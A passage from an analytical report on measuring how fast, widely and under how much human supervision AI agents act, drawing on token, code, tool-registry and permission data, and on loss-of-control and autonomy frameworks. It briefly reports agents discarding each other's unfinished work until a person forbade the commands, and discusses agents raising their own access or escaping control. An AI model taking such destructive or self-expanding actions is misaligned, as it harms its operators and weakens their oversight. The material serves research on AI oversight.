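The time delay depends on what an action affects. Users of Claude Code first received the new version 34 days after the merge, which was plenty of time to look for faults. But about two minutes into the main translation run, agents sharing the same files began to run commands that set aside or discarded each other's unfinished work, and Sumner had to forbid those commands. Williams and Yampolskiy allow for this by asking analysts to consider each thing that a system can affect. An agent with access to email, files and payments would therefore have a separate delay for each kind of action.

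Human attention is harder to defend as an indicator. Sumner's attention would score highly, yet in the busiest hour the agents made 695 commits (saved sets of changes), or one every five seconds. Hours of monitoring mean little without the number of actions in those hours, which the review load includes. Observability has a similar gap because its scale covers only a system's inner workings. A language model would score near zero even if a complete log showed everything it did, although the log is often more useful for stopping an action than knowledge of the model's inner workings.

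Correctability can also change while the agent stays the same. Williams and Yampolskiy point out that operators who rely on automation become less able to take back control, like a driver who is out of practice when a self-driving system fails. A rating made in the first month of an agent's use may therefore be too generous a year later.

The proposal gives no formula for combining the factors. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a day's delay does not help if nobody checks for a week. Calculating the time left to intervene avoids this problem, because that time equals the delay minus both the wait for a check and the time needed to stop the action.

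### Why raw speed misleads

Measures based on running time can change when an agent gets faster, even if it does the same work. Suppose an agent makes 120 tool calls in an hour to close a firm's monthly accounts, and a newer model makes the same calls in half an hour. The agent's unsupervised running time would halve, although it does as much alone as before and its supervisor has half as long to step in. If each call takes 30 seconds to check, the review load rises from one hour to two per hour of operation, but the accounts still need one hour of checking in total. Publishing the load per task as well as per hour would show whether the agent had become faster or its tasks needed more checking.

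Measuring agents individually can also understate how fast a group acts. If ten agents each make one call a minute, each works no faster than a quick human clerk, but one person supervising all ten has only six seconds for each call. Actions per supervisor per hour would measure this.

Speed also matters little when people can easily undo what an agent did. An agent might reformat ten thousand documents in a minute, but a firm that keeps the old copies can restore them next week. An agent that sends one email a day is far slower, yet nobody can take back the email. Most changes become harder to undo as other people build on them. Bun's developers, for example, would find it harder to return to Zig after months of new work in Rust. For reversible actions, a speed indicator should therefore compare review times with the point at which undoing the action becomes difficult, rather than with the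 moment the agent acted.

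## Comparing the scale of AI and human action

An agent that works no faster than a clerk can still do most of an office's work if the office runs enough copies of it. Indicators can report the scale of AI action as a volume, which is a count, or as a share of all activity of that kind. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its own agents, with about 30,000 agents working at any one time. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, which gives roughly 190,000 agent decisions per employee in a month.

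The volume of agent activity at Anthropic helps in estimating how much checking the agents need. It can't be used to calculate the share of Anthropic's decisions that agents make, because nobody has a matching count for staff, and a manager's decision to start a project isn't the same unit as an agent's decision to open a file. The volume can also grow while the share falls, if the staff's work grows faster.

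### The missing denominator

In most fields, nobody publishes the numbers needed to calculate the action share. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) describes this gap for AI-related harm. If reports of harm double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much, and only the number of uses could show which. The numerator of the action share is the number of AI decisions, which is the denominator of Santoro's rate, but calculating the share also requires a count of the decisions in which AI had no part.

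Adoption figures help little in measuring how much AI shapes hiring. Santoro cites a Harvard Business School report estimating that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, software that stores and sorts job applications, and that more than 90% of employers with such systems rely on them for first-cut decisions. But the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes is unknown, because employers don't have to disclose when AI takes part in screening, vendors don't report volumes, and no regulator tracks automated hiring decisions at scale.

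Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 applications. One uses its software to sort them by date, and a recruiter reads them all. The other lets its software reject 900 before anyone looks. Both count as adopters, but software makes none of the first company's rejections and most of the second's. The total is probably not hard to find here, since each employer knows how many people applied. What is missing is a mark on each application showing whether a person or a program turned it down. (Some of these programs only apply a fixed rule, such as a required degree, and one would have to decide whether that counts as AI.)

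In healthcare, it is unclear what to count. Santoro considers three candidates: every model output, every documented decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter in which an AI system is active. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient stays in a month, and an AI system is active in 6,000 of them, or 60%. If its clinicians record 200,000 decisions that month and respond to an AI recommendation in 8,000, the share of decisions is only 4%. If each of the 6,000 stays triggers 300 model outputs, there are 1.8 million outputs, but no share can be calculated because clinicians produce nothing that corresponds to a model output.

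The clinical decision is the most sensible of these units, since doctors make such decisions with and without AI. Most electronic health records do not flag which decisions AI informed, although Santoro thinks better logging could fix this. Even then, the 4% would measure how often AI advises clinicians, who would still be the ones acting.

Self-driving cars are the exception, because a mile is the same unit whether a person or an AI drives it. Santoro points out that regulators can already draw on mandatory reports, vehicle registrations and data from the cars themselves. Regulators use the miles to calculate crash rates, but dividing automated miles by all miles driven would give an action share for driving.

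### Agent and human tokens on OpenRouter

Data from the model marketplace OpenRouter seem to compare agents with people directly. PPC Land's *Agents burn 5x more tokens than humans as Zapier traffic drops* reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, published the figures in a newsletter on 21 August 2026. According to Inc. Russia, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people used 1.4 trillion, a ratio of 5.2 to 1. Inc. Russia describes both figures as seven-day averages, which could mean a daily average over one week or the total for a typical week, but the ratio is the same in both cases.

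Agents overtook people in token use on OpenRouter on 6 February 2026, according to Inc. Russia, and their use has since grown 14-fold while human use has grown 2.8-fold. These figures are consistent with each other, since dividing agents' 7.3 trillion tokens by 14 and people's 1.4 trillion by 2.8 gives about 0.5 trillion in both cases. Renascence's *AI agents overtake humans as top token users on OpenRouter* gives the date as February 2025, but this appears to be a mistake, because PPC Land's account of the August 2026 newsletter describes the 14-fold growth as happening "since February".

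OpenRouter does not know who is behind a request, so it classifies each API key (the password-like code that a customer's software sends with every request) as agent, human or mixed. It uses a combined score from seven signals, including how often the key's requests call tools, how many turns a conversation has and how much time passes between requests. A small change in behaviour can therefore move all the traffic of a key near a boundary into another group. The mixed group grew 4.7-fold over the same period, and the gap between agents and people depends on how one divides that group between them.

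"Human" tokens are the text that models process when people chat with them, so they don't measure human work. Someone who answers fifty emails without AI adds nothing to either the human or the agent count. The figures show how people use models on one platform, and agents' 84% of the combined 8.7 trillion tokens is not their share of all actions. SaaStr's *Agents just passed humans in token usage*, an account of a talk with OpenRouter's chief operating officer, calls the data a fair proxy for global trends because half the volume comes from outside the United States. But this geographical spread does little to make the data representative if the customers are mostly developers and people's chats in ChatGPT's own app never pass through OpenRouter.

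Repeated reading inflates the agents' token total. A model has no memory between steps, so the software usually sends it the whole history of the task each time. If an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and adds 1,000 tokens at each of 50 steps, it processes 1,725,000 input tokens, of which only 59,000 (3%) are new. If it did the same work in 100 steps of 500 tokens, it would process about 3,475,000, twice as many, with almost no more new text. Providers keep the processed history in a temporary cache so that rereading costs less.

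Andreessen Horowitz put the cached share of agents' tokens at more than 85%. Excluding cached tokens leaves agents with at most about 1.1 trillion of their 7.3 trillion, less than the 1.4 trillion for people. People may not be ahead, though, because chat programs also resend earlier messages, so some of the human tokens must be cached too. The two sides would be level if 22% of human tokens were cached, and agents would lead if the share were higher. The comparison can't be settled without knowing that share. It also depends on the cached share for agents, which Renascence puts at nearly 70%. That would leave agents with about 2.2 trillion new tokens, more than people have even if none of theirs are cached.

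Cached tokens do belong in the count when estimating demand for computer memory, which interests many of the people who quote these figures.

### Code written by AI

Software companies have better data, because every change to their code leaves a record and they can often tell whether AI wrote it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic put Claude's share of contributions to its code at more than 90% in September 2026.

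The change from 80% to 90% may not be a real increase. The May figure measures merged code, while Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also does not state how much of Claude's code is put into use without human editing. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that third parties have not verified several of its internal metrics. The company also sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure.

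A high AI share does not mean that people write less code. The prospectus also gives the average daily volume of code per engineer for July to September 2026 as more than 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all of them their own, would contribute 4,500 at 45 times that rate. If Claude wrote 90% of those, the engineer would still write 450, more than four times as many as before. Claude's share would have to be 97.8% for the engineer's own output to stay at 100 lines. "More than 90%" covers both cases, and the two figures may not count the same thing, so they don't show whether Anthropic's engineers write more code by hand than in 2024 or have nearly stopped. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports only that they spend more time directing and reviewing.

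Estimates of AI's share of code written outside the AI companies also depend on the denominator. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code makes 2.6 million commits a week on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, or 4.5% of all public commits. That implies about 58 million public commits a week. GitHub handles about 275 million commits a week in total, and Claude Code's share of those is under 1%. The lower percentage is certainly too low, because it doesn't count Claude Code's commits to private projects. The higher one covers only public code and leaves out every other AI tool. Commits also vary widely in size.

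### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that covers all its AI research, including work other than programming. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The levels run from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it finds a problem, decides what to do about it, and develops, tests and deploys the solution by itself. At AL3, "collaborates", AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

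According to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the measured work was at AL3 or above, and none reached AL5. The share of work counted as AI-run could therefore be over 90%, 26% or zero, depending on which level is used as the threshold.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic made the index. The company sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out the tasks in each category and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

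The method improves on counting lines or tokens because it has a denominator, a list of the company's work that includes work AI doesn't touch. But the list comes from a single month, so it probably misses tasks that people did in February and had dropped by July. It will also go out of date as the research changes.

The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate how much the work changed. Suppose Claude can almost complete 30 of 100 tasks from a single high-level prompt. All 30 count as AL3. If the next model needs slightly less direction, 26 of them might move to AL4 at once, and the index would jump from 0% to 26% even though Claude had only taken on a little more of each task. Claude can also take over much more of the work within AL3 while the share it leads stays the same. Publishing the share of work at every level would help with both problems.

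Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. A Claude judge might overrate Claude's part, or it might underrate it by relying on written records in which people may take credit for Claude's work. It isn't clear which error is larger. An outside group could find out by rating a random sample of the tasks itself.

METR, an outside group, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers guessed that AI was the main reason, but cautioned that the speed-up might not extend to messier tasks. Anthropic's redactions kept them from publishing more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was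 speeding up the research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR's doubling is far smaller than the 45-fold increase in code per engineer. The two figures have different baselines, one a year earlier and the other the 2024 average, but that can't explain most of the gap. Much of the extra code evidently contributes little to better models, which is a reason to distrust code volume as a measure of consequence. METR had access that few outsiders get. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of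 information from companies".

### Two definitions of a machine trader

Financial regulators ran into these difficulties more than a decade ago, when they tried to measure how much stock market activity came from high-frequency traders. These firms or trading desks use algorithms to buy and sell very quickly, usually with the firm's own money, and often cancel orders a fraction of a second after placing them. *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets* (Bouveret, Guillaumie et al., 2014), a report for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), examined 100 stocks from nine EU countries in May 2013. Its data covered about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, such as new, changed and cancelled orders, from 12 trading venues.

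One study measured high-frequency trading in the same market in two ways. The first method identified 20 of the 394 trading groups as high-frequency firms, based on company websites, press articles and industry events, and counted all of their trading. The second counted all of a firm's trading in a stock if the quickest 10% of its order changes and cancellations in that stock came in under 100 milliseconds.

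| What the share measures | High-frequency firms | Trading with very fast orders |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

Most of the difference comes from investment banks, which accounted for 61% of the value traded. The first method excludes their fast trading because high-frequency trading is not their main business. The second method counts about a third of the banks' trading as high-frequency, which contributes 22 of its 43 percentage points. Bouveret and colleagues treat the first method's figures as a lower bound and the second's as a probable upper bound, since the second can also count a bank's slower trades for clients if the bank has a fast trading desk.

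The estimate also depends on the cut-off of 100 milliseconds. The share of value traded falls to 37% with a cut-off of 50 milliseconds and rises to 60% with one of 500 milliseconds. The bounds are also unreliable at individual exchanges. On the Spanish exchange, the first method gave 0%, because no high-frequency firm was a direct member there, while the second gave 32%. On the Italian exchange, the lower bound (25%) was higher than the upper bound (20%).

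The methods could also show change in opposite directions. Germany's law on high-frequency trading came into force on 15 May 2013, in the middle of the sample. On Deutsche Börse, the main German exchange, the high-frequency firms' share of value traded fell from 23% to 19% after that date, while the share measured by order speed rose from 34% to 36%. These are small movements within one month, and the ESMA report finds no clear pattern in them. Still, someone could have picked a definition to support a claim that the law had worked, or that it hadn't.

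The same choice arises when counting AI agents. A list of companies that sell agents would miss the agents inside ordinary banks and insurers, much as the list of 20 groups missed the banks' high-speed trading desks. OpenRouter's seven signals work like the order-speed test and have the same weakness, which is that someone has to choose the cutoff.

Since January 2018, the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation has required investment firms that report trades to their regulator to identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and, separately, the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. For those trades, the regulator no longer needs to infer from a firm's speed or reputation whether a machine was involved.

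An algorithm's share of trades can differ greatly depending on which of the two labels is counted. Suppose a portfolio manager decides to buy 100,000 shares and an algorithm splits the purchase into 400 trades. All 400 reports list a person for the decision and an algorithm for the execution, so the algorithm's share of these trades is 100% by execution and 0% by decision. An email that an agent sends on its user's instructions would be labelled the same way if email systems kept such records, but only financial trades must be labelled.

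The labels have limits even in finance. Firms assign the labels themselves, so the regulator relies on them to do it accurately. The related EU definition of algorithmic trading, which the ESMA report quotes, is also broad. It includes a computer that decides only the timing of an order, with little or no human involvement, but not software that only passes orders to an exchange. A fixed rule written twenty years ago and a model that learns from the market can both appear as "algorithm", so the reports measure how much trading is automated but don't separate AI from older software.

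## Comparing the scope of AI and human action

Trading algorithms place a large share of the orders on stock exchanges, but their scope is narrow because they don't settle insurance claims or answer a company's email. Scope includes the range of task domains (fields of work such as software, finance or healthcare) and places in which an agent acts, the kind of environment it works in, and the permissions it holds, even those it has never used. The environment matters because an agent confined to one booking system can do far less than one that can open any website.

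The range of tasks AI agents handle affects how easily people could take the work back. An insurer whose AI agents only approve refunds could probably return that job to its clerks within weeks. If the agents also handled hiring, purchasing and accounts, the insurer would have to rebuild several departments at once.

### The effective number of domains

Counting the fields in which agents are active is a crude measure of breadth, since one medical email among a million software edits would add a whole field. The effective number of domains takes each field's share of the activity into account:

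effective number of domains = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared domain shares)

Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how much a few firms dominate a market. If agents do 90% of their work in software and 10% in one other field, the sum is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the effective number of fields is 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22. If they spread their work evenly over twelve fields, the effective number is 12.

| Mix of agent activity over twelve fields | Sum of squared shares | Effective number of domains |
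|---|---|---|
| 90% software, 10% in one other field | 0.820 | 1.22 |
| 90% software, 10% spread evenly over the other eleven | 0.811 | 1.23 |
| 50% software, 50% spread evenly over the other eleven | 0.273 | 3.67 |
| Even over all twelve | 0.083 | 12 |

The top two rows show a weakness of the measure. When agents enter ten new fields at about 1% each, the effective number rises by only 0.01, although someone worried about the spread of AI control would want to know about the expansion. The measure should therefore be reported with a count of the fields above some minimum level of activity.

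The effective number can also fall while agents do more in every field. Suppose agents carry out 90 actions in software and 10 in finance, and a year later 270 in software and 20 in finance. The effective number drops from 1.22 to 1.15. The effective number describes how agents divide their own activity, so comparing them with people requires the same calculation for human work or, better, an action share for each field.

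### Agent tools by field of work

The most detailed public data on the breadth of agents' work come from Stein's study of 177,436 agent tools for the UK's AI Security Institute. Developers publish these tools in bundles called MCP servers, each of which usually connects agents to one service, such as a calendar. Stein collected servers from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and from GitHub projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star (a user's bookmark). To check coverage, Stein took 1,366 servers from two well-known lists and found that all of them were already in the data.

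The search produced 73,338 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 discarded those that were only documentation or unrelated code, and Stein kept only servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388. Stein recorded the tools as of October 2025 for servers created before that month, and as of February 2026 for newer ones. The data therefore exclude tools that developers added to older servers after October.

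The language model that linked each tool to an occupation for the stakes ratings also sorted the tools into twelve fields of work. Software and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of downloads. Business management, finance and customer service together account for 18% of the tools and 5% of downloads, and healthcare for about 1% of the tools. By the formula above, the effective number of domains is about 2.0 for published tools and 1.2 for downloads. Developers have built tools for a somewhat wider range of work than people download them for.

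Human reviewers, who did not see the model's answers, chose the same field as the model for 78% of servers and 74% of tools. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because the model put 68% of servers in software, and a reviewer who always answered "software" would have matched it about that often. Labelling errors can't explain a share as high as 90%, but they make the figures for small fields unreliable. If just 1% of the tools labelled as software were really for healthcare, that would add about 1,200 tools to the 1,642 now labelled as healthcare.

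The download figures cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, those available from the two main sites for JavaScript and Python packages. They count installations, not use, so a developer whose coding agent starts on a fresh virtual machine every morning may add a download every day, while a company that installs a server once and runs it for a year adds only one. Servers that run on a provider's own computers, such as the ready-made connectors in chatbots, need no download and aren't counted. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

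Downloads are also concentrated in a few servers. The top 1% (13 servers) account for 79.3% of downloads on the JavaScript site, and another 13 account for 42.9% on the Python site. Mislabeling one of these servers could noticeably change the overall shares.

Stein compares the tools with published data on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. Computer and mathematical work made up 30.4% of Comet's queries in mid-2025, compared with 92.0% of tool downloads on the same occupational scale and about half of use on Anthropic's API. The effective number of domains for Comet is between 4.4 and 9.9, depending on how its large "other" category is divided, while for tool downloads it is 1.2 either way. The concentration in software therefore partly reflects who downloads tools from developer sites. However, a Comet query may only ask for information, so a wide range of queries doesn't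 necessarily mean a wide range of actions.

These figures cover only agents. For comparison, Stein gives the distribution of the world's workers, 1.8% of whom are in computer and mathematical occupations. This shows that agents are unusually concentrated in software, but because it counts workers rather than their actions, it can't show the share of a field's actions that agents take.

### From reading to acting, and from closed to open environments

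Agents' scope also widened as action tools grew from 27% to 65% of downloads. Stein's blog post for the Institute gives the starting share as 24%, without explaining the difference. The post probably uses an earlier version of the data, since several of its other series end in January 2026, a month before those in the full study. The discrepancy matters little, because the rise is 38 percentage points from 27% and 41 from 24%.

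The starting share is also less certain than the final one. There were only about 80,000 downloads in January 2025, compared with 14 million a year or so later, so a few early packages could have determined the starting share. Still, Stein found a larger rise, from 21% to 71%, among tools published by registered companies such as PayPal and Google, which suggests that the shift wasn't confined to hobbyists' projects. Most of the shift came from tools that let an agent operate a computer or a web browser, such as Microsoft's server for Playwright, a program that controls browsers automatically.

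Perception tools, which only read or look things up, are still the largest category by number published, at 50.6%, compared with 36.0% for tools that take actions. Someone who counted published tools without considering downloads would conclude that agents mostly read.

Stein also sorted servers by how open their environment is. A narrow-purpose server connects an agent to one defined system, such as a company's customer database, while a general-purpose server has fewer built-in limits and lets the agent work on the open web or anywhere on a computer. General-purpose servers rose from 41% to 50% of downloads. Action tools made up 94% of general-purpose downloads, and 95% of perception tool downloads were for narrow-purpose servers.

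This finding depends on judging openness, which is difficult. Six reviewers agreed with the model's labels for openness 72% of the time, the lowest agreement for any of Stein's main categories. It is also unclear how far the rise will go, because a curve fitted to the monthly data levels off at 55% with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 100%.

General-purpose tools make the domain shares much harder to interpret. Suppose that of 100 tool uses, 90 are labelled "software" and 10 "finance", so the effective number of domains is 1.22. If 40 of the 90 are uses of a browser tool with which agents shop, book travel, apply for permits and order medicine in equal amounts, the true mix is 50 uses in software and 10 in each of five other fields, including finance, and the effective number is 3.33. A figure based on tools' labels could therefore stay low and steady while the scope of AI action increases.

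Stein suggests counting published "skills" as well. These are files of instructions for carrying out a particular workflow with an agent's general tools, so they indicate the intended use more clearly than the tools do. They still show only what people have prepared agents to do.

### Where the downloads come from

According to Stein, about half of the downloads of action tools came from the United States, roughly 20% from Western Europe, and 5% each from China and Singapore. These figures cover only 528 servers and are based on the internet addresses of machines that downloaded packages from the Python site between November 2024 and October 2025. China's share is probably too low because the site's users are mostly Western. The addresses also show where the machines are, which may not be where their users are. If a company in Nairobi runs its agents in a data centre in Virginia, its downloads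 count as American, even though the agents may be acting on accounts in Kenya.

The effective number can also be calculated for places, but the result depends heavily on how one divides the world. With four regions (the United States, China, Europe and everywhere else), Stein's figures for all tools give 3.0 effective places for downloads and 2.0 for the world's workers. Agents therefore appear more widely spread than people, even though the United States has about half of the downloads and under 5% of the workers. This happens because 68% of workers live in "everywhere else", which the formula treats as a single place. Dividing it into countries would correct this. The same problem arises with fields of work, so a scope index needs categories that contain roughly similar numbers of people.

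### Tools that AI helped to write

Agents can also widen their own scope by writing the tools that other agents use. In the full study's data, the share of newly published servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if at least one of four signs dated from the project's first month: a note naming an AI tool as co-author, a configuration file for a coding agent, changes made by a known AI account, or mentions of AI tools in developers' messages. The first-month rule excluded projects that switched to AI tools later.

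The method misses a lot of AI assistance. Stein ran Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, on the descriptions of 197 projects. It flagged 85 as AI-generated, but Stein's signs appeared in only 24 of those 85 projects. The two methods measure different things, since a developer may write the code and let a chatbot write the description. But copying code from a chatbot leaves none of the four signs, so the true share is probably higher than 62%.

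The rise could partly be an illusion for the same reason. Coding agents add their co-author notes automatically, so a move from chatbots to coding agents would raise the measured share even if developers used no more AI. "AI-assisted" also covers everything from a corrected typo to a server written from a one-line request. The figure doesn't show that agents are choosing which tools to build.

If agents start writing tools as they need them, public data will become less useful. An agent that writes a program to move money, runs it and deletes it adds nothing to the count of payment tools. Stein expects the method to stop working at that point.

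### A trial on payments

Stein tried the method on payments, where regulators want early warning because agents could make fast and irreversible transfers. The number of servers that can carry out payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein's blog post reports a similar rise, from 46 to over 1,200 by January 2026, and notes that many cryptocurrency tools send money directly, so there may be no bank to reverse a mistaken payment.

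The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold over thirteen months, while the number of all published tools grew about 36-fold, from 4,888 to 177,436. Servers and tools are different units, but the similarity suggests that payments grew roughly in line with everything else. The type of payment server that developers are adding is more worrying than the growth.

The trial does show that tool monitoring can give early warning. In Stein's example, a wallet server for the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025 and became an official product in April. Coinbase did not announce an agent wallet on its website until the middle of the year, and surveys of financial firms had not yet recorded such wallets. A regulator watching GitHub would have had several months' notice.

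However, that notice concerned a possibility. The trial can't show how many payments agents made, how large they were, or whether people approved them. Stein recommends using tool data to decide which firms to question and whose usage data to request.

### Cohere's larger count

*Automation's Early Footprint* (2026), by Cohere, a company that sells AI models to businesses, bases its comparison on 696,291 tools from 123,069 servers. Cohere collected them from seven public directories in May 2026, counting each server once even if several directories listed it. The set has nearly four times as many tools as Stein's and more than six times as many servers. Little of the difference can be growth, because the two collections were made only three months apart. Stein took servers from two main sources and left out those without any stars, which removed many abandoned projects.

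Both studies found that software dominates. Cohere found that computing accounts for most of the tools it could match to an occupation, and describes this as the same concentration that Stein reported. The studies used different collections and matching rules, so it is unlikely that either study's choices alone produced the result. But both rely on public directories that grew out of the software world, so they probably share a bias towards developers' work. The agreement also covers only what developers publish, because Cohere has no data on downloads or use.

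The Stein and Cohere studies differ greatly in how much work they find agents able to do. Stein had a model match each tool to the closest occupational task, so nearly every tool received one. Cohere counted a tool only if it performs the task itself, rather than informing someone who does it or handling a single step. Only 2.6% of the tools, or roughly 18,000, met this criterion. They match 1,380 tasks, about 15% of those in the O\*NET database that software could perform. Of 923 occupations, 419 have no matching tools.

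Cohere calls the 2.6% a floor, because companies also build private tools that no directory lists. Including those tools would raise the number that pass, but it would raise the percentage only if private tools pass more often than public ones. Cohere argues that they would, since companies tend to build them for routine office processes, which occupational databases describe well, but it has no data on this.

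Another problem with the strict test is that it judges tools one at a time, while agents combine them. Cohere sorted the tools that failed into 1,136 categories of work, and 693 of these cover recognisable pieces of work that are smaller than a recorded task. An agent with one tool for looking up a customer, another for changing an order and a third for sending email could handle a complaint, although none of the three would pass alone. The 2.6% is therefore too low an estimate of how much work agents could take over, while Stein's near-universal matching is too generous.

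Breadth across occupations is also a poor guide to which parts of a job the tools cover. In the 178 occupations with enough data, Cohere found that tools in computing and healthcare tend to cover the more specialised tasks, while those in law and production tend to cover the routine ones. The healthcare result is based on only five occupations. Two fields with the same number of tools could therefore differ in whether agents or people do the most skilled work.

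### Power that an agent holds but has not used

Counts of actions, downloads and tools do not measure what an agent could do on a given day if it tried. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, uses three terms that help describe this.

An AI system's deployment context is what people intend it to do and where they use it. An AI system that transcribes a military archive and one that helps to select targets are both used in a military environment, but only the second use is high-stakes. Affordances are the "environmental resources and opportunities for affecting the world" available to a system, such as an internet connection or email software. Permissions are the system's authorisations to use them.

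Affordances and permissions are separate, and an agent usually needs both to act. Stix and colleagues give the example of a system that can open a social media site and read posts but has no permission to publish. Another might have permission to publish but no access to the site. A count of affordances would include the site for the first system, and a count of permissions would include publishing for the second, although neither can post.

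Suppose an insurer's agent has permission to approve refunds, email customers, pay suppliers, edit staff records and create user accounts. In March it approves 1,000 refunds and sends 1,000 emails, using two of its five permissions. In April the insurer adds payroll to its permissions, and the agent does the same work as before. Every measure based on actions stays the same, but a fault or a hijacked instruction could now stop everyone's wages. A scope indicator should therefore report both the number of permissions held and the number used, which in April are six and two.

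The gap between the two figures can help identify permissions that an agent does not need. Stix and colleagues recommend the principle of least privilege, a standard rule in computer security that gives each user or program only the access its task requires. Permissions that an agent has not used for months are good candidates for removal. Some should stay, though, because an agent that shuts off a gas valve in an emergency may go years without needing to do so.

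Permissions are hard to count because, like general-purpose tools, a single one can allow many kinds of action. Permission to run any program on a computer may include the power to read every file, send messages and delete records. Stix and colleagues point out that an agent with this permission can act without its user's knowledge. They add that access to cloud accounts and credentials could let a system allocate resources to itself or raise its own level of access. A measure should count everything such a permission can lead to, which someone has to trace. Limits can matter as much as the permission itself, since paying suppliers up to $100 is very different from paying them any amount.

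Stix and colleagues raise a larger concern about unused power, describing a "state of vulnerability" in which a highly advanced future system has, or could acquire, enough access and capability to cause severe harm, but nothing has yet set it off. They expect competition to push companies and governments towards wider permissions, and they argue that a malfunction will then probably cause a loss of control eventually, because nobody can guarantee that none will ever occur. This last step is weak, because a risk that nobody can rule out may still be very small, and they give no estimate of its size. But the concept is useful for measurement even if one rejects the prediction, because an indicator based only on past actions would stay at zero until the harm began.

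Permission records could also supply some of the missing data on people, since many organisations manage access for staff and software through the same systems. If five employees and three agents can change the payroll, agents hold 37.5% of the accounts with that power, even if only people have ever used it. This figure measures access rather than likely activity, because it doesn't account for how many copies of an agent share an account.

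## How much humans supervise the actions AI systems take

Two agents can have the same permissions and take the same actions under very different levels of human supervision, so counting their actions does not measure supervision. Suppose an insurer's agent prepares a $4,000 refund for the wrong customer. If a clerk has to approve refunds, the clerk can compare the name with the claim and reject the refund before it is paid. If the agent pays immediately and the clerk reads the log on Friday, the clerk can only ask for the money back. If nobody reads the log, the mistake lasts until the right customer complains.

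An indicator of supervision has to record each time a person approves, interrupts or reviews an AI action. These are worth counting separately because approval comes before an action takes effect, interruption comes while the agent is still working, and review comes afterwards, when it may only be possible to repair any damage. Approval also leaves someone answerable for the action.

### Five levels of autonomy

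Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by how far their developers designed them to work without the user. They follow one request through five versions of an agent, all with the same model and tools. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What happens with the request |
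|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user edits the agent's plan, hands over the reading, keeps the data analysis and can take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work and asks which topics to pursue, and the user can comment or pause it but not take over |
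| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs a sign-off, for example for a password or the report's format |
| 5 | Observer | The agent delivers a finished report, and the user can only read its log or switch it off |

Developers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and it need not match the agent's ability. An agent that has to consult its user before every step has little autonomy, even if it is very capable. A program that can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching.

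The scale has two weaknesses as a measure of supervision. First, it describes how developers meant people to use an agent, which may differ from how people actually use it. A level 4 agent whose user approves everything unread is in practice close to level 5, and Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" as an open question for level 4. Second, they define the user as whoever issues the request, which may be another AI agent, so a level 3 agent could consult its user often without involving any person.

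One proposed way to test an agent's level of autonomy is to give it tasks with no help and then add help, starting with simple approvals, until it succeeds often enough. This would show how much help the agent needs, but not how much its users supervise it.

### What Anthropic measured

The most detailed public data on supervision in practice come from Anthropic's February 2026 study. It used the sample of 998,481 tool calls that Claude also scored for risk, along with data from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish but almost all of the work is programming.

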